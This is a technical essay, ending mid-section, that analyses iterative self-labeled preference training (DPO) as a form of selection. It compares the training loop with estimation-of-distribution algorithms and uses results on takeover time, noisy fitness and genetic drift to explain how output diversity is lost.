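# Selection pressure and loss of diversity in iterative preference training on self-labeled outputs

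## The training loop described as selection

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers usually train one first on a very large body of writing, then on examples or judgments of how it should respond. Preference training belongs to this later stage. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the model to favor the preferred response. In iterative preference training, developers repeat this in rounds, each time with fresh responses from the current model. Human judgments are slow and costly to collect, so many versions are self-labeled, meaning that software ranks the responses without new human judgments.

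Researchers have noted two side effects. The first is diversity collapse, in which responses to the same prompt can become more alike. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) found that output diversity fell over the rounds while accuracy rose. The second is that training can amplify a labeler's errors while it improves quality. A labeler may systematically reward something other than quality, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists favoring verbose answers as a known failure of this kind.

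Neither effect would surprise someone who works on evolutionary computation, the family of optimization methods that generate candidate solutions, discard the worse ones and build new candidates from the better ones. Strong selection is a well-known cause of lost diversity in these methods. Whether the resemblance explains anything about language models depends on how closely the training loop matches the algorithms that the field's theory describes.

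### One round, one prompt

For each prompt $x$, the current model randomly samples $K$ responses from its policy, which is its probability distribution over responses. Published values of $K$ range from 4 to 50. A labeler scores all $K$ responses. In the standard recipe, the highest-scoring response becomes the winner $y_w$, the lowest-scoring one becomes the loser $y_l$, and the other $K-2$ are not used. If the top and bottom scores are equal, the prompt yields no pair.

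The model then trains on the pair with direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived as a substitute for reinforcement learning against a separate reward model. For one pair it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\bigr), \qquad h(y) = \log \bigl(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr).$$

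Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$. The log ratio $h(y)$ measures how much more likely a response has become than it was under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps the difference between the two log ratios to a number between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss restrains departure from the reference. Gradient descent on the loss, averaged over all pairs, pushes the winner's log probability up and the loser's down.

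This formula doesn't include the labeler's scores, so a pair with scores of 9 and 2 enters the loss exactly as a pair with scores of 5.1 and 5.0 does. The standard recipe is therefore rank-based, meaning that only the order of the scores matters, whereas proportional selection would give a much better response correspondingly more influence. For a single pair, the loss also keeps falling as the gap between the two log ratios widens, so it never reaches a minimum at any finite gap. If the same kind of response always wins, the update is limited in large part by the learning rate and the number of steps.

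Pairs do differ in weight, though for another reason. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the gradient for each pair is scaled by $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, where $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times the log ratio for that response. A pair that the model already orders correctly, relative to the reference, therefore gets less weight.

At the end of the round, the updated model replaces the old one and generates the next batch of responses. The reference model may also be updated, or it may stay fixed. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used a rolling reference, the model from the previous round. Both log ratios are then zero when a round begins, so every pair starts with the same factor of one half, regardless of earlier rounds. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a fixed reference, the model at initialization.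 A pair that repeats a preference the model has already learned then starts with a smaller factor, and the loss still measures departure from the original model. Rafailov and colleagues credit the penalty on departure with keeping generations diverse and preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. With a rolling reference, that penalty applies only to departure within each round.

### Where the labels come from

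The simplest labeler is a fixed reward model, a separate network that scores each response and does not change during the loop. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, used one to pair the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses. They also tried retraining the reward model between rounds on labels from another language model.

The model can also judge its own responses. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) prompted their self-rewarding language models to grade each response out of five. Coarse grades produce many ties. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) compares two models that each wrote four responses to each of 5,000 prompts per round. With the model as judge, a round gave between 2,957 and 3,696 usable pairs, so no selection took place on a large share of prompts.

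Agreement among samples can determine which response is preferred without a judge. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled eight responses to each math problem and counted the votes for each final answer. If the most common answer had at least half of the votes, they preferred a response with that answer to one with the least common answer. Their loss departs from the rank-based pattern because it depends on the size of the gap. They multiplied it by the vote margin divided by the number of samples, so a 7-to-1 vote gets a weight of 0.75 and a 4-to-1 vote gets 0.375.

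Pang et al. and Wu et al. ran the same kind of loop but used answer keys to pair correct responses with incorrect ones. Their systems are not self-labeled, since the labels come from outside, but their results still help separate the effects of the loop from those of a bad labeler.

The choice of labeler determines whether a response's fitness stays fixed during training. A fixed reward model gives each response the same score in every round. When the model is the judge, training changes the scorer as well as the responses. When the label is based on agreement among responses, a response scores well because its answer is already common, and *Co-RL* (2026) proves that majority-vote rewards reinforce whichever answer is currently most common. Biologists would call this frequency-dependent fitness, and results that assume fixed fitness do not automatically apply to it.

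### The correspondence

| Term | Meaning in evolutionary computation | Counterpart in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The candidates present in one generation | The $K$ responses to a prompt, or the policy that generates them |
| Fitness | The value on which candidates compete | The labeler's score |
| Selection | The rule that decides which candidates shape the next generation | The choice of the best and worst responses as a training pair |
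| Inheritance | What passes from one generation to the next | The model's parameters after the DPO update |
| Mutation | Random change that introduces new variants | Random choice of tokens (words or word pieces) during sampling |
| Drift | Loss of variants through the chance of finite sampling | Responses that miss the sample by luck, or lose through noise in the scores |

The rows for selection and inheritance are nearly literal, while others fit less well. Pang and colleagues ran a control that bears on inheritance. Their 70-billion-parameter model answered 73.1% of grade-school math problems correctly after one round and 78.0% after two. One round with twice as many pairs reached only 74.8%, so passing the updated model on to generate new responses raised accuracy more than extra data from the old model did.

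Inheritance can also be weaker, with only the data passing from one round to the next. *Echo Chamber* (2025) describes a loop in which the newest model generates the samples, but training restarts each time from the original base model. Small models in that loop shifted more slowly toward one dominant answer format than under reinforcement learning, and the researchers suspect the restarts are why. Inheritance is stronger when a model judges its own responses, because its judgments as well as its responses shape the next model. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) names both generating the candidates and ranking them as ways that earlier models influence the training of later ones.

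Mutation is a poorer match. In a genetic algorithm, a mutation alters one parent, and its descendants inherit the change. A language model instead draws each new response from its whole distribution, without altering a parent. The sampling temperature works somewhat like a mutation rate, since raising it flattens the probabilities before each draw. Pang and colleagues raised it from 0.8 to 1.3 in their later rounds, hoping to keep finding enough wrong answers to use as losers. Prasad and colleagues faced the same shortage and drew eight additional responses at a higher temperature.

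### Where the mapping is loose

Each round of training changes a parametric model, which then generates the next responses. The loop does not copy winning responses into the next round or delete losing ones, so the responses themselves do not reproduce.

Suppose a toy policy stores one weight for each of four possible responses, whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A DPO step multiplies the winner's weight by some factor, divides the loser's by the same factor and leaves the other two alone. Rescaling then makes the total one again. With a factor of 1.65, if the most likely response beats the least likely, the probabilities become 0.54, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.05. The two unselected responses lose probability but stay above zero, and the ratio between them doesn't change. If the least likely response beats the most likely instead, the probabilities become 0.27, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.18, so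 the unselected responses gain. An unselected response therefore loses probability when the winner was already clearly more common than the loser, which is also when diversity is most at risk.

Because real models share parameters across all responses, training can behave in ways that no standard selection scheme does. Pang and colleagues found that the winners' log probability fell during plain DPO training, though the gap to the losers still widened because the losers' fell faster. Any probability that both responses in a pair lose must go to responses outside the pair, possibly ones that no labeler has scored. Adding a term that directly rewards the winner's probability reversed the fall, and one round of training then gave 73.1% accuracy on the math problems, compared with 61.8% for plain DPO.

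Training on one prompt also changes a model's answers to others, whereas isolated biological populations evolve separately. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports this effect in reinforcement learning with majority-vote labels. Held-out problems on which most samples were wrong acquired a correct majority at about three times the rate expected from resampling alone. Selection within each prompt cannot explain this, since those problems were never in training. The effect was helpful in that case, but a quirk that the labeler rewards on some prompts could spread to others in the same way.

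*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives grounds for a more basic objection to describing the training loop as selection. It classes gradient training within one model as "developmental optimisation", closer to the growth of an organism than to the evolution of a species. On that account, the units that evolve are whole trained models, which developers copy, modify, deploy or abandon. The objection is fair against theory that needs parents and offspring, such as Price's equation, which splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect transmission. It is weaker against theory about probability distributions under repeated selection, which a branch of evolutionary computation studies.

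### The closest relative

An estimation-of-distribution algorithm (EDA) keeps a probability model instead of a population. It samples candidates from the model, selects among them by fitness, refits the model to the selected ones and samples again. Krejca and Witt (2018), in *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms*, note that all the EDAs that have been analyzed theoretically discard their samples after every iteration and keep only the model. Gupta, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Computation*, say that in principle any generative model can serve as the probability model. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) already treats a language model as an EDA when its prompt contains the selected parents and its output supplies the children, although the model is not retrained.

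The compact genetic algorithm, one member of the family, closely resembles DPO. It searches over strings of zeros and ones and stores, for each position, the probability of a one. In each iteration, it draws two strings and compares their fitness. It moves the stored probability a fixed step toward the fitter string's value at each position where the strings differ, and changes nothing where they agree. The size of the fitness gap does not affect the update, as in DPO. The rule about agreement also has a partial counterpart in DPO, because if two responses open with the same words, those words contribute equally to both log ratios and cancel out of the loss. The parallel ends after the first difference, because a language model's probability for each word depends on all the words before it.

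Unlike most EDAs, DPO trains on losers as well as winners. An EDA usually refits to the selected samples only, which for a language model is ordinary fine-tuning on the winners. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned this way, the rejected responses also became more likely, almost as likely as the winners. DPO widens the gap in likelihood between the two, so at least on these data it discriminates more sharply than a literal EDA would.

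The older theory of populations is still relevant. According to *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020), a population is itself a simple probability model, uniform over its members, so classic algorithms are special cases of estimation-of-distribution algorithms. A richer model can also generalize, producing new responses that resemble past winners without repeating any of them. How much variety survives therefore depends on how the model is fitted as well as on the selection rule. According to *Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), a distribution sharply peaked around the selected samples leaves little for the next generation to explore.

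EDAs also show that drift can occur without reproduction. Krejca and Witt describe algorithms whose model, when all samples are equally fit, does not change on average. In any single run, however, the stored probabilities wander until they reach 0 or 1, where they stay, so designers often forbid values too close to either end. The same process can occur in the training loop. Prasad and colleagues choose at random among the responses that share the winning answer, so which wording is reinforced depends on chance. A language model gives every response some probability, but a response can become rare enough to be extinct in practice. A response with a probability of 0.001 has a 0.4% chance of appearing among four samples and about a 5% chance among fifty. If it never appears, the labeler cannot reward it. Many experimenters also cut off the least likely tokens when sampling, which makes some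 responses impossible to sample.

### Three meanings of lost diversity

"Loss of diversity" can refer to the samples, the policy or the answers. For samples, it means that more of the $K$ responses drawn are identical or share most of their phrases. The number of distinct samples depends on $K$ and the temperature, so it can change while the model stays the same.

The policy's entropy for a prompt $x$ is $H = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log_2 \pi(y \mid x)$, in bits. It is zero if one response has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more responses.

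Judging whether a model gives fewer kinds of answer requires a rule for when two responses count as the same in content, such as giving the same final number in a math problem or taking the same position in an essay.

Measures of diversity can disagree badly. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over 1,024 wordings of a single answer has an entropy of 10 bits, and eight samples from it will almost always be distinct. A second policy that chooses evenly among four different answers, with one fixed wording for each, has an entropy of 2 bits, and eight samples from it contain at most four distinct texts, but it offers four times as many answers. The first policy is therefore more diverse if an experimenter counts distinct texts, but less diverse if they count distinct answers.

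The labeler determines which of these losses selection can cause directly. Votes on final answers don't depend on wording, so if phrasing narrows in that loop, the cause must be drift or the way the model generalizes. A reward model or a judge scores the full text, so it can select on wording too. Prasad and colleagues had trouble finding losers partly because all eight responses to a problem increasingly ended in the same answer. That convergence can be what training should achieve on a math problem with one correct result, but it would be a defect on a request for a poem.

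## Rank-based and proportional selection: proofs and simulations from evolutionary computation

How quickly selection removes variety depends on how the selection rule turns fitness into copies. The standard rules differ so much that, given the same scores, one can leave a population nearly unchanged while another makes it nearly uniform. The mathematics is simplest for a population of $N$ candidates under selection alone. Each new generation consists of $N$ independent draws from the previous one.

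### Four selection rules

Let rank 1 be the worst candidate and rank $N$ the best, with no ties. The candidate of rank $k$ has fitness $f_k$.

| Rule | Probability that one draw picks rank $k$ | Adjustable setting |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $f_k / \sum_j f_j$ | None |
| Linear ranking | $\frac{1}{N}\left[2-c+2(c-1)\frac{k-1}{N-1}\right]$ | $c$, the expected copies of the best candidate, from 1 to 2 |
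| Tournament | $\left[k^s-(k-1)^s\right]/N^s$ | $s$, the number of contestants |
| Truncation | $1/(TN)$ for the best $TN$ candidates, otherwise 0 | $T$, the fraction kept |

The tournament formula comes from counting the draws in which rank $k$ wins. These are the draws in which all $s$ contestants rank $k$ or lower, minus those in which all of them rank $k-1$ or lower.

Only the proportional rule uses the fitness values themselves. It has no parameter for adjusting selection pressure, as *Hitting times of local and global optima in genetic algorithms* (2016) points out, so an experimenter who wants more pressure has to rescale the fitness function. According to Stillwell (2001), it was the only rule in use for about fifteen years, partly because it seemed intuitively right. Baker brought ranking into genetic algorithms in 1985, and Whitley argued for it in 1989.

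One argument for rank-based selection is that fitness values often don't measure how much better one candidate is than another. Stillwell observes that a candidate with fitness 0.5 is better than one with 0.4, but not necessarily 25% better. The same caution applies to a reward model trained only on comparisons, because its scores have no natural zero.

### How the best candidates multiply

*A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (Goldberg and Deb, 1991) derives how a class of equally fit candidates grows under each selection rule. It treats the expected number of copies as the actual number, which removes chance from the problem.

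Under proportional selection, a class with share $P_i$ grows by the ratio of its fitness to the population's mean fitness. The mean is the same divisor for every class, so it cancels when the equation runs for many generations:

$$P_i(t) = \frac{f_i^{\,t}\,P_i(0)}{\sum_j f_j^{\,t}\,P_j(0)}.$$

For tournaments, it is easier to follow $Q = 1-P$, the share of everything except the best class. A draw misses the best class only if all $s$ contestants come from outside it, so $Q(t+1) = Q(t)^s$ and therefore $Q(t) = Q(0)^{s^t}$. Truncation simply multiplies the best class by $1/T$ each generation until it fills the population. Under linear ranking, the best class follows

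$$P(t+1) = c\,P(t) - (c-1)\,P(t)^2.$$

Binary tournaments obey the same equation. Suppose the better of the two contestants wins with probability $p$. Both contestants belong to the best class with probability $P^2$, and that class then wins for certain. Exactly one belongs to it with probability $2P(1-P)$, and the class then wins with probability $p$. Adding the two cases gives $2pP - (2p-1)P^2$, which is the ranking equation with $c = 2p$. The two rules are therefore equal in expectation, although ranking sorts the whole population and a tournament only compares pairs. Blickle and Thiele (1995) proved the correspondence for the whole expected distribution of fitness after selection.

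The equality also lets us calculate how much unreliable comparisons weaken selection. If a judge picks the better of two candidates 75% of the time, regardless of how far apart they are, the result is linear ranking with $c = 1.5$, and at 50% there is no selection.

### Takeover time

Goldberg and Deb's main yardstick is takeover time, the number of generations the best candidate needs to grow from one copy to $N-1$ copies. For tournaments, this means solving $(1-1/N)^{s^t} = 1/N$. For large $N$ the exponent $s^t$ must reach about $N \ln N$, so

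$$t^* \approx \frac{\ln N + \ln \ln N}{\ln s}.$$

With 256 candidates and two contestants per tournament, the best candidate takes over in about 10.5 generations. Linear ranking with $c=2$ takes the same time. With the 75% judge, iterating the ranking equation gives about 22 generations.

The takeover time under proportional selection depends on the fitness values. Goldberg and Deb spread them evenly between 0 and 1, with one candidate at each value. The share outside the best class is then $(1-1/N)^{t+1}$, and the takeover time is $N \ln N - 1$, or about 1,400 generations for 256 candidates. Takeover requires an exponent of about 1,420 under both rules, but the exponent doubles each generation under binary tournaments and rises by only one under proportional selection. In simulations with 256 candidates, the growth curves closely matched the equations for both rules.

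The gap between 10 and 1,400 generations depends on near-ties at the top of that population, where the runner-up is only about 0.4% less fit than the best candidate. With only two fitness levels, one 1.5 times the other, the proportional formula would give a takeover time of about 27 generations, which is slower than binary tournaments but of the same order of magnitude.

### Why proportional pressure fades

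In the evenly spread population, both rules start by doubling the best candidate's share. Under proportional selection, the growth factor is the best fitness divided by the mean, and the mean rises as poor candidates disappear. After $t$ generations the mean is about $(t+1)/(t+2)$, so the growth factor is about $(t+2)/(t+1)$, which falls from 2 at the start to 1.09 after ten generations and 1.01 after a hundred. The rule removes weak candidates quickly and then selects almost equally among the good ones that remain.

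Under linear ranking with $c=2$, the best class's share of the population, $P$, grows by a factor of $2-P$ each generation. This factor stays close to 2 until $P$ is sizable, however small the class's lead in fitness. After ten generations, the best class makes up about 98% of the population under ranking, compared with 4% under proportional selection.

Selection intensity describes the same difference for a single generation. It is the rise in mean fitness from one act of selection, measured in standard deviations of fitness. Proportional selection raises the mean from $\bar f$ to $\bar f + \sigma^2/\bar f$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, so its intensity is $\sigma/\bar f$. The intensity falls as the candidates converge, and also if an experimenter adds the same positive constant to every score, even though the differences between scores stay the same.

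A small example shows both effects. Three types of response have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 and starting shares of 20%, 50% and 30%. Selection runs for five rounds, again with no randomness. Entropy measures the variety among the types.

| Rule and rewards | Best type | Second type | Third type | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 50% | 30% | 1.49 |
| Proportional, original rewards | 40% | 59% | 2% | 1.09 |
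| Proportional, second reward raised to 0.999 | 28% | 70% | 1% | 0.95 |
| Proportional, 10 added to each original reward | 22% | 52% | 26% | 1.47 |
| Binary tournaments, any of these rewards | 99.9% | 0.1% | Almost 0% | 0.01 |

When the second reward rises to 0.999, proportional selection keeps the top two types in almost their original ratio of two to five. Binary tournaments still eliminate nearly all of the second type because its rank has not changed. If a gap of 0.001 is well within the labeler's error, losing that type brings no real improvement.

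Proportional selection depends on the reward's zero point, which is arbitrary, and it fails with negative scores because they can produce negative probabilities. One fix is to weight each candidate by $e^{f/\tau}$ instead of its score $f$, where $\tau$ sets the selection pressure. Adding a constant to every score then multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized, but the sizes of the gaps between scores still affect selection.

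### The opposite case

Proportional selection reduces diversity much faster than binary tournaments when 1% of the population has fitness 100 and the rest has fitness 1. Under proportional selection, the fitter group grows to 50% of the population after one round and 99% after two. Under binary tournaments, it grows to only 2% after one round and doesn't pass half of the population until the seventh.

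A tournament of size $s$ can multiply a type's share by at most $s$, whatever its score, while proportional selection has no such cap. The cap matters most when an extreme score is a mistake. If a reward model greatly overrates one odd response, copies of that response can fill half the population under proportional selection before a later round can correct the error.

*Evolutionary Computing*, a set of lecture slides adapted from Eiben and Smith's 2014 textbook, describes two failures of proportional selection. A highly fit candidate can take over early, and selection pressure fades late in a run, when fitness values are similar. Ranking was an attempt to fix both, so it was partly a defense against premature convergence, the loss of variety before a search has found good solutions. This history is evidence against any simple claim that ranking causes collapse and proportional selection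 prevents it.

A high cap gives little protection, though. A tournament with 50 contestants would lift the same outlier from 1% to about 40% in one round. A ranking rule can also be very aggressive because of how it replaces candidates. Whitley's Genitor algorithm chooses parents by linear ranking but always deletes the worst candidate to make room for the new one. Goldberg and Deb calculated that its best candidates initially multiply by $e^c$ per generation, or about 7.4 when $c=2$, compared with 2 under ordinary linear ranking. They suspected that the resulting premature convergence was why Whitley had turned to large or multiple populations.

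### What weak pressure costs

Slow takeover preserves variety, but it can also keep a search from progressing. Dang, Eremeev and Lehre (2019), in *Runtime Analysis of Fitness-Proportionate Selection on Linear Functions*, studied bit strings of length $n$ whose fitness is a weighted sum of their bits. Each new string is a mutated copy of a selected parent. They proved that, with a large enough population and a standard mutation rate, proportional selection is overwhelmingly likely to need a number of generations exponential in $n$ to find the best string.

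The proof depends on the expected number of copies of the best candidate. The population's mean fitness stays above roughly half of the maximum, so even a perfect string would get only about two copies on average. Standard mutation flips one bit per string on average and leaves about 37% of copies unchanged. Two copies therefore yield only 0.74 intact ones on average, fewer than the one needed to replace the original. A tournament of three would yield about 1.1 intact copies.

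Larger populations don't make proportional selection efficient, at least on OneMax, a simple benchmark where fitness is the number of ones in a string of $n$ bits. According to *Lower Bounds for Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms via Negative Multiplicative Drift* (2020), the first analysis of the mutation-only simple genetic algorithm, from 2009, gave a near-exponential lower bound on runtime for every population size polynomial in $n$.

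*Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) shows the same weakness in a smaller example, an algorithm with one parent $x$ and one child $y$. The child replaces the parent with probability $f(y)/(f(x)+f(y))$. On a string of 100 bits scored by OneMax, a step from 99 ones to 100 has a 50.3% chance of acceptance, and a step down to 98 has a 49.7% chance. Selection barely favors the better string near the top, and the algorithm takes exponential time.

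Dang and colleagues also proved that an experimenter can restore polynomial time by lowering the mutation rate to the order of $1/n^2$, so that good strings survive copying, or by scaling the fitness exponentially. They note that applied researchers have often found proportional selection competitive, despite its theoretical weakness. Their negative theorem concerns search with fresh mutations every generation, so it doesn't apply directly to a training loop. But it shows that a selection rule can preserve variety and still be a poor choice, because it keeps mediocre candidates along with good ones.

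### How many candidates go unselected

Takeover time follows a single winner over many generations. Blickle and Thiele proposed a measure for one generation, the loss of diversity, defined as the proportion of candidates that selection never picks. For tournaments of size $s$ they estimated it as

$$s^{-1/(s-1)} - s^{-s/(s-1)},$$

which gives 25% for two contestants and 47% for four.

These estimates are too low. Motoki (2002), in *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes*, simulated tournaments in populations of 50 and found average losses of 43% and 56%. The original calculation compared the expected distribution of fitness before and after selection, as though every candidate received exactly its expected number of copies. It therefore missed candidates that were expected to receive a copy but by chance were not selected.

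Motoki derived the exact value from the selection probabilities. A candidate that one draw picks with probability $p_k$ escapes all $N$ draws with probability $(1-p_k)^N$. Averaging over the population gives

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-p_k)^N.$$

With no selection, every $p_k$ is $1/N$ and the loss approaches $1/e$, or 37%, as the population grows. Binary tournaments raise this limit to 43%, and tournaments of four raise it to 56%. With ten or more candidates, the loss for either tournament size is within two percentage points of its limit.

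More than a third of the candidates therefore disappear each generation even when selection is random. Binary tournaments add only about six percentage points. Random losses affect all types equally and leave their expected shares unchanged, whereas selection based on fitness keeps removing the same types. Loss of diversity also counts individual candidates, so it can be high even when every type survives, if each type has many copies.

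The same formula confirms that proportional selection can lose more. In a population of 100 with one candidate at fitness 100 and the rest at 1, the expected loss is about 60% under proportional selection but only about 37% under binary tournaments, because nearly all the contests are ties.

The table below compares these measures. The intensity and variance are calculated with Blickle and Thiele's formulas, as Stillwell restates them, and assume that fitness is normally distributed before selection. The losses are Motoki's values for very large populations.

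| Rule | Takeover time, 256 candidates | Selection intensity | Fitness variance remaining | Loss of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | None | 0 | 100% | 37% |
| Binary tournament, or linear ranking with $c=2$ | 10.5 | 0.56 | 68% | 43% |
| Tournament of 4 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 49% | 56% |
| Tournament of 8 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 37% | 70% |
| Truncation, best half kept | 8 | 0.80 | 36% | 57% |

Rank-based rules differ in their effects. Tournaments of four and truncation at one half leave about the same share of candidates unselected, but the tournaments raise mean fitness more and leave more variation in fitness. Truncation removes the lower half and gives the remaining candidates equal chances of selection. A tournament of four strongly favors the best candidates but still gives weak ones a small chance.

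### Noisy fitness

Every comparison so far has used true fitness, but a labeler's scores usually contain error. In *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, Miller and Goldberg (1995) extended the theory of tournaments to noisy scores. They modeled the winner as the largest of several random scores, and their predictions of convergence speed on OneMax were accurate for a wide range of tournament sizes and noise levels.

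Suppose a score is the true fitness, with variance $\sigma_f^2$, plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_N^2$. Selection raises the mean score by $I$ standard deviations of the score, but only the fraction $\sigma_f^2/(\sigma_f^2+\sigma_N^2)$ of that rise is real. In standard deviations of true fitness, the intensity falls from $I$ to

$$\frac{I}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_N^2/\sigma_f^2}}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the fitness does, the intensity of a binary tournament drops from 0.56 to 0.40.

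Sastry and Goldberg (2004), in *Let's Get Ready to Rumble*, give an approximate form of Miller and Goldberg's result for convergence time. On OneMax with strings of length $\ell$, in an algorithm that recombines parents without mutation, it is

$$t_c = \frac{\pi}{2I}\sqrt{\ell}\,\sqrt{1+\sigma_N^2/\sigma_f^2}.$$

For 100 bits and binary tournaments, this gives about 28 generations without noise and 39 when the noise variance equals the fitness variance. Even without noise, the search takes much longer than the takeover time of about ten generations, because it has to assemble the best string from parts of different candidates. Takeover time is calculated for a population that already contains a copy of that string.

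Noise therefore slows the loss of variety through selection, but it also slows improvement. Its influence grows during a run. As the candidates become equally good, $\sigma_f^2$ shrinks while the noise stays the same, so selection becomes closer to a random draw.

All of this assumes that errors are independent of the candidate and drawn anew at each evaluation. If a labeler consistently overrates long answers, length acts as part of fitness, and selection spreads it as effectively as any real merit.

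### Drift in finite populations

Random draws alone can eventually make a population uniform. In *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025) ran genetic algorithms without mutation, starting from random 100-bit strings that all had the same fitness. With independent draws, all the strings became identical after an average of 205 generations in populations of 100, 394 in populations of 200 and 818 in populations of 400, or roughly twice the population size.

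Drift is slow compared with selection. In a population of 100, binary tournaments spread a single best candidate to every member in about nine generations. A collapse within a few rounds at that size would suggest selection or some other cause, not drift alone. With only four candidates, however, drift should eliminate all but one in fewer than ten generations.

Two algorithms with equal selection pressure can lose variety to chance at very different speeds, depending on how they turn selection probabilities into copies. Baker's stochastic universal sampling replaces $N$ independent draws with $N$ evenly spaced picks from one random starting point. When all candidates have equal probability, each gets exactly one copy, and Gulayeva and colleagues saw no population become uniform within 100,000 generations. They also compared the two sampling methods under linear ranking with $c=2$, in populations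 of 300 equally fit strings with random ranks. Populations became uniform after an average of 448 generations with independent draws and 1,195 with Baker's method.

Selection can also lose the best candidate by chance. In a large population, a candidate with one copy has about a 13% probability of never being drawn for a binary tournament in a given generation. If comparisons are noisy, it can also lose the tournaments it does enter. Goldberg and Deb's equations omit these chance losses because they track only the expected number of copies.

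For the estimation-of-distribution algorithms that most resemble the training loop, the relevant quantity is the size of each model update. Doerr and Zheng (2019), in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs*, analyzed a neutral bit, a position in the string that has no effect on fitness. In the compact genetic algorithm, the stored probability $p$ that this bit is one still moves by a fixed step $\delta$ toward the winning sample's value, even though the bit did not affect which sample won.

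The steps average zero, but their variances, each $2\delta^2 p(1-p)$, add up over time. Doerr and Zheng proved that the expected time until the probability reaches 0 or 1 is of order $1/\delta^2$. They also bounded the chance of early drift: the probability stays within a distance $\gamma$ of its starting value of one half for $T$ iterations with probability at least

$$1 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{2\delta^2 T}\right).$$

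By contrast, a bit that decides every comparison always steps in the same direction, so the number of iterations it needs grows roughly as $1/\delta$, apart from a logarithmic factor. With a step of 0.01, selection takes a few hundred iterations and drift takes thousands. Halving the step roughly doubles the time for selection but quadruples it for drift. If DPO behaves like the compact genetic algorithm in this respect, smaller updates should protect neutral variety more than they slow real improvement.

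Doerr and Zheng obtained a similar result for population-based incremental learning, which moves its model a fraction $\rho$ (the learning rate) of the way toward the average of the $\mu$ best samples. The drift time is of order $\mu/\rho^2$. Selecting more samples therefore slows drift proportionally, and lowering the learning rate has a stronger effect, since halving $\rho$ roughly quadruples the drift time. If $\rho=1$, each new model depends only on the latest selected samples, and the drift time is of order $\mu$.

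These theorems concern positions with two possible values, whereas a language model chooses each token from a large vocabulary. *Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms for Multi-Valued Decision Variables* (2023) extends the analysis to $r$ values per position. Applying Doerr and Zheng's method directly would make drift appear $r$ times stronger than it does under the newer bound. The positions are still independent of one another in this model.

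A population can also lose the better value of a feature that matters only slightly. Goldberg and Deb explain that a value with little effect on fitness can become fixed early because it happened to occur in candidates that were excellent for other reasons. By the time the more important positions have converged and the small effect could influence selection, the better value may be gone, and only mutation can restore it. A turn of phrase could spread through winning responses in the same way, without any labeler preferring it.

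The population size needed to prevent this depends on how much guidance fitness provides. Krejca and Witt review results by Shapiro for the case $\rho=1$. On OneMax, where every bit contributes to fitness, avoiding drift requires a population of at least about $\sqrt n$ for strings of length $n$, and later proofs show that drift can still occur at sizes up to the order of $\sqrt n \log n$. On the Needle function, one string has high fitness and all others are equal, so selection has no fitness differences to act on until that string is sampled. Making drift unlikely on Needle requires a population of at least the order of $2^{n/2}/\sqrt n$, which is more than $10^{14}$ for 100 bits.

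## Mathematical models of repeated training on a fixed reward

A round of training changes a policy, but it can be compared to selection in a population under idealized conditions: the policy can represent any distribution over responses, samples are unlimited, and each round reaches its optimum. One round then multiplies the probability of each response by some factor and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The training rule is proportional selection if the factor is proportional to a fitness value, and rank-based selection if the factor depends only on how many responses score lower. The reward is assumed to stay the same in every round, which fits a frozen reward model but not a model that scores its own responses.

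### Exponential weighting

Reinforcement learning against a reward model usually maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The policy that maximizes this objective is

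$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$, because it equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ plus a constant.

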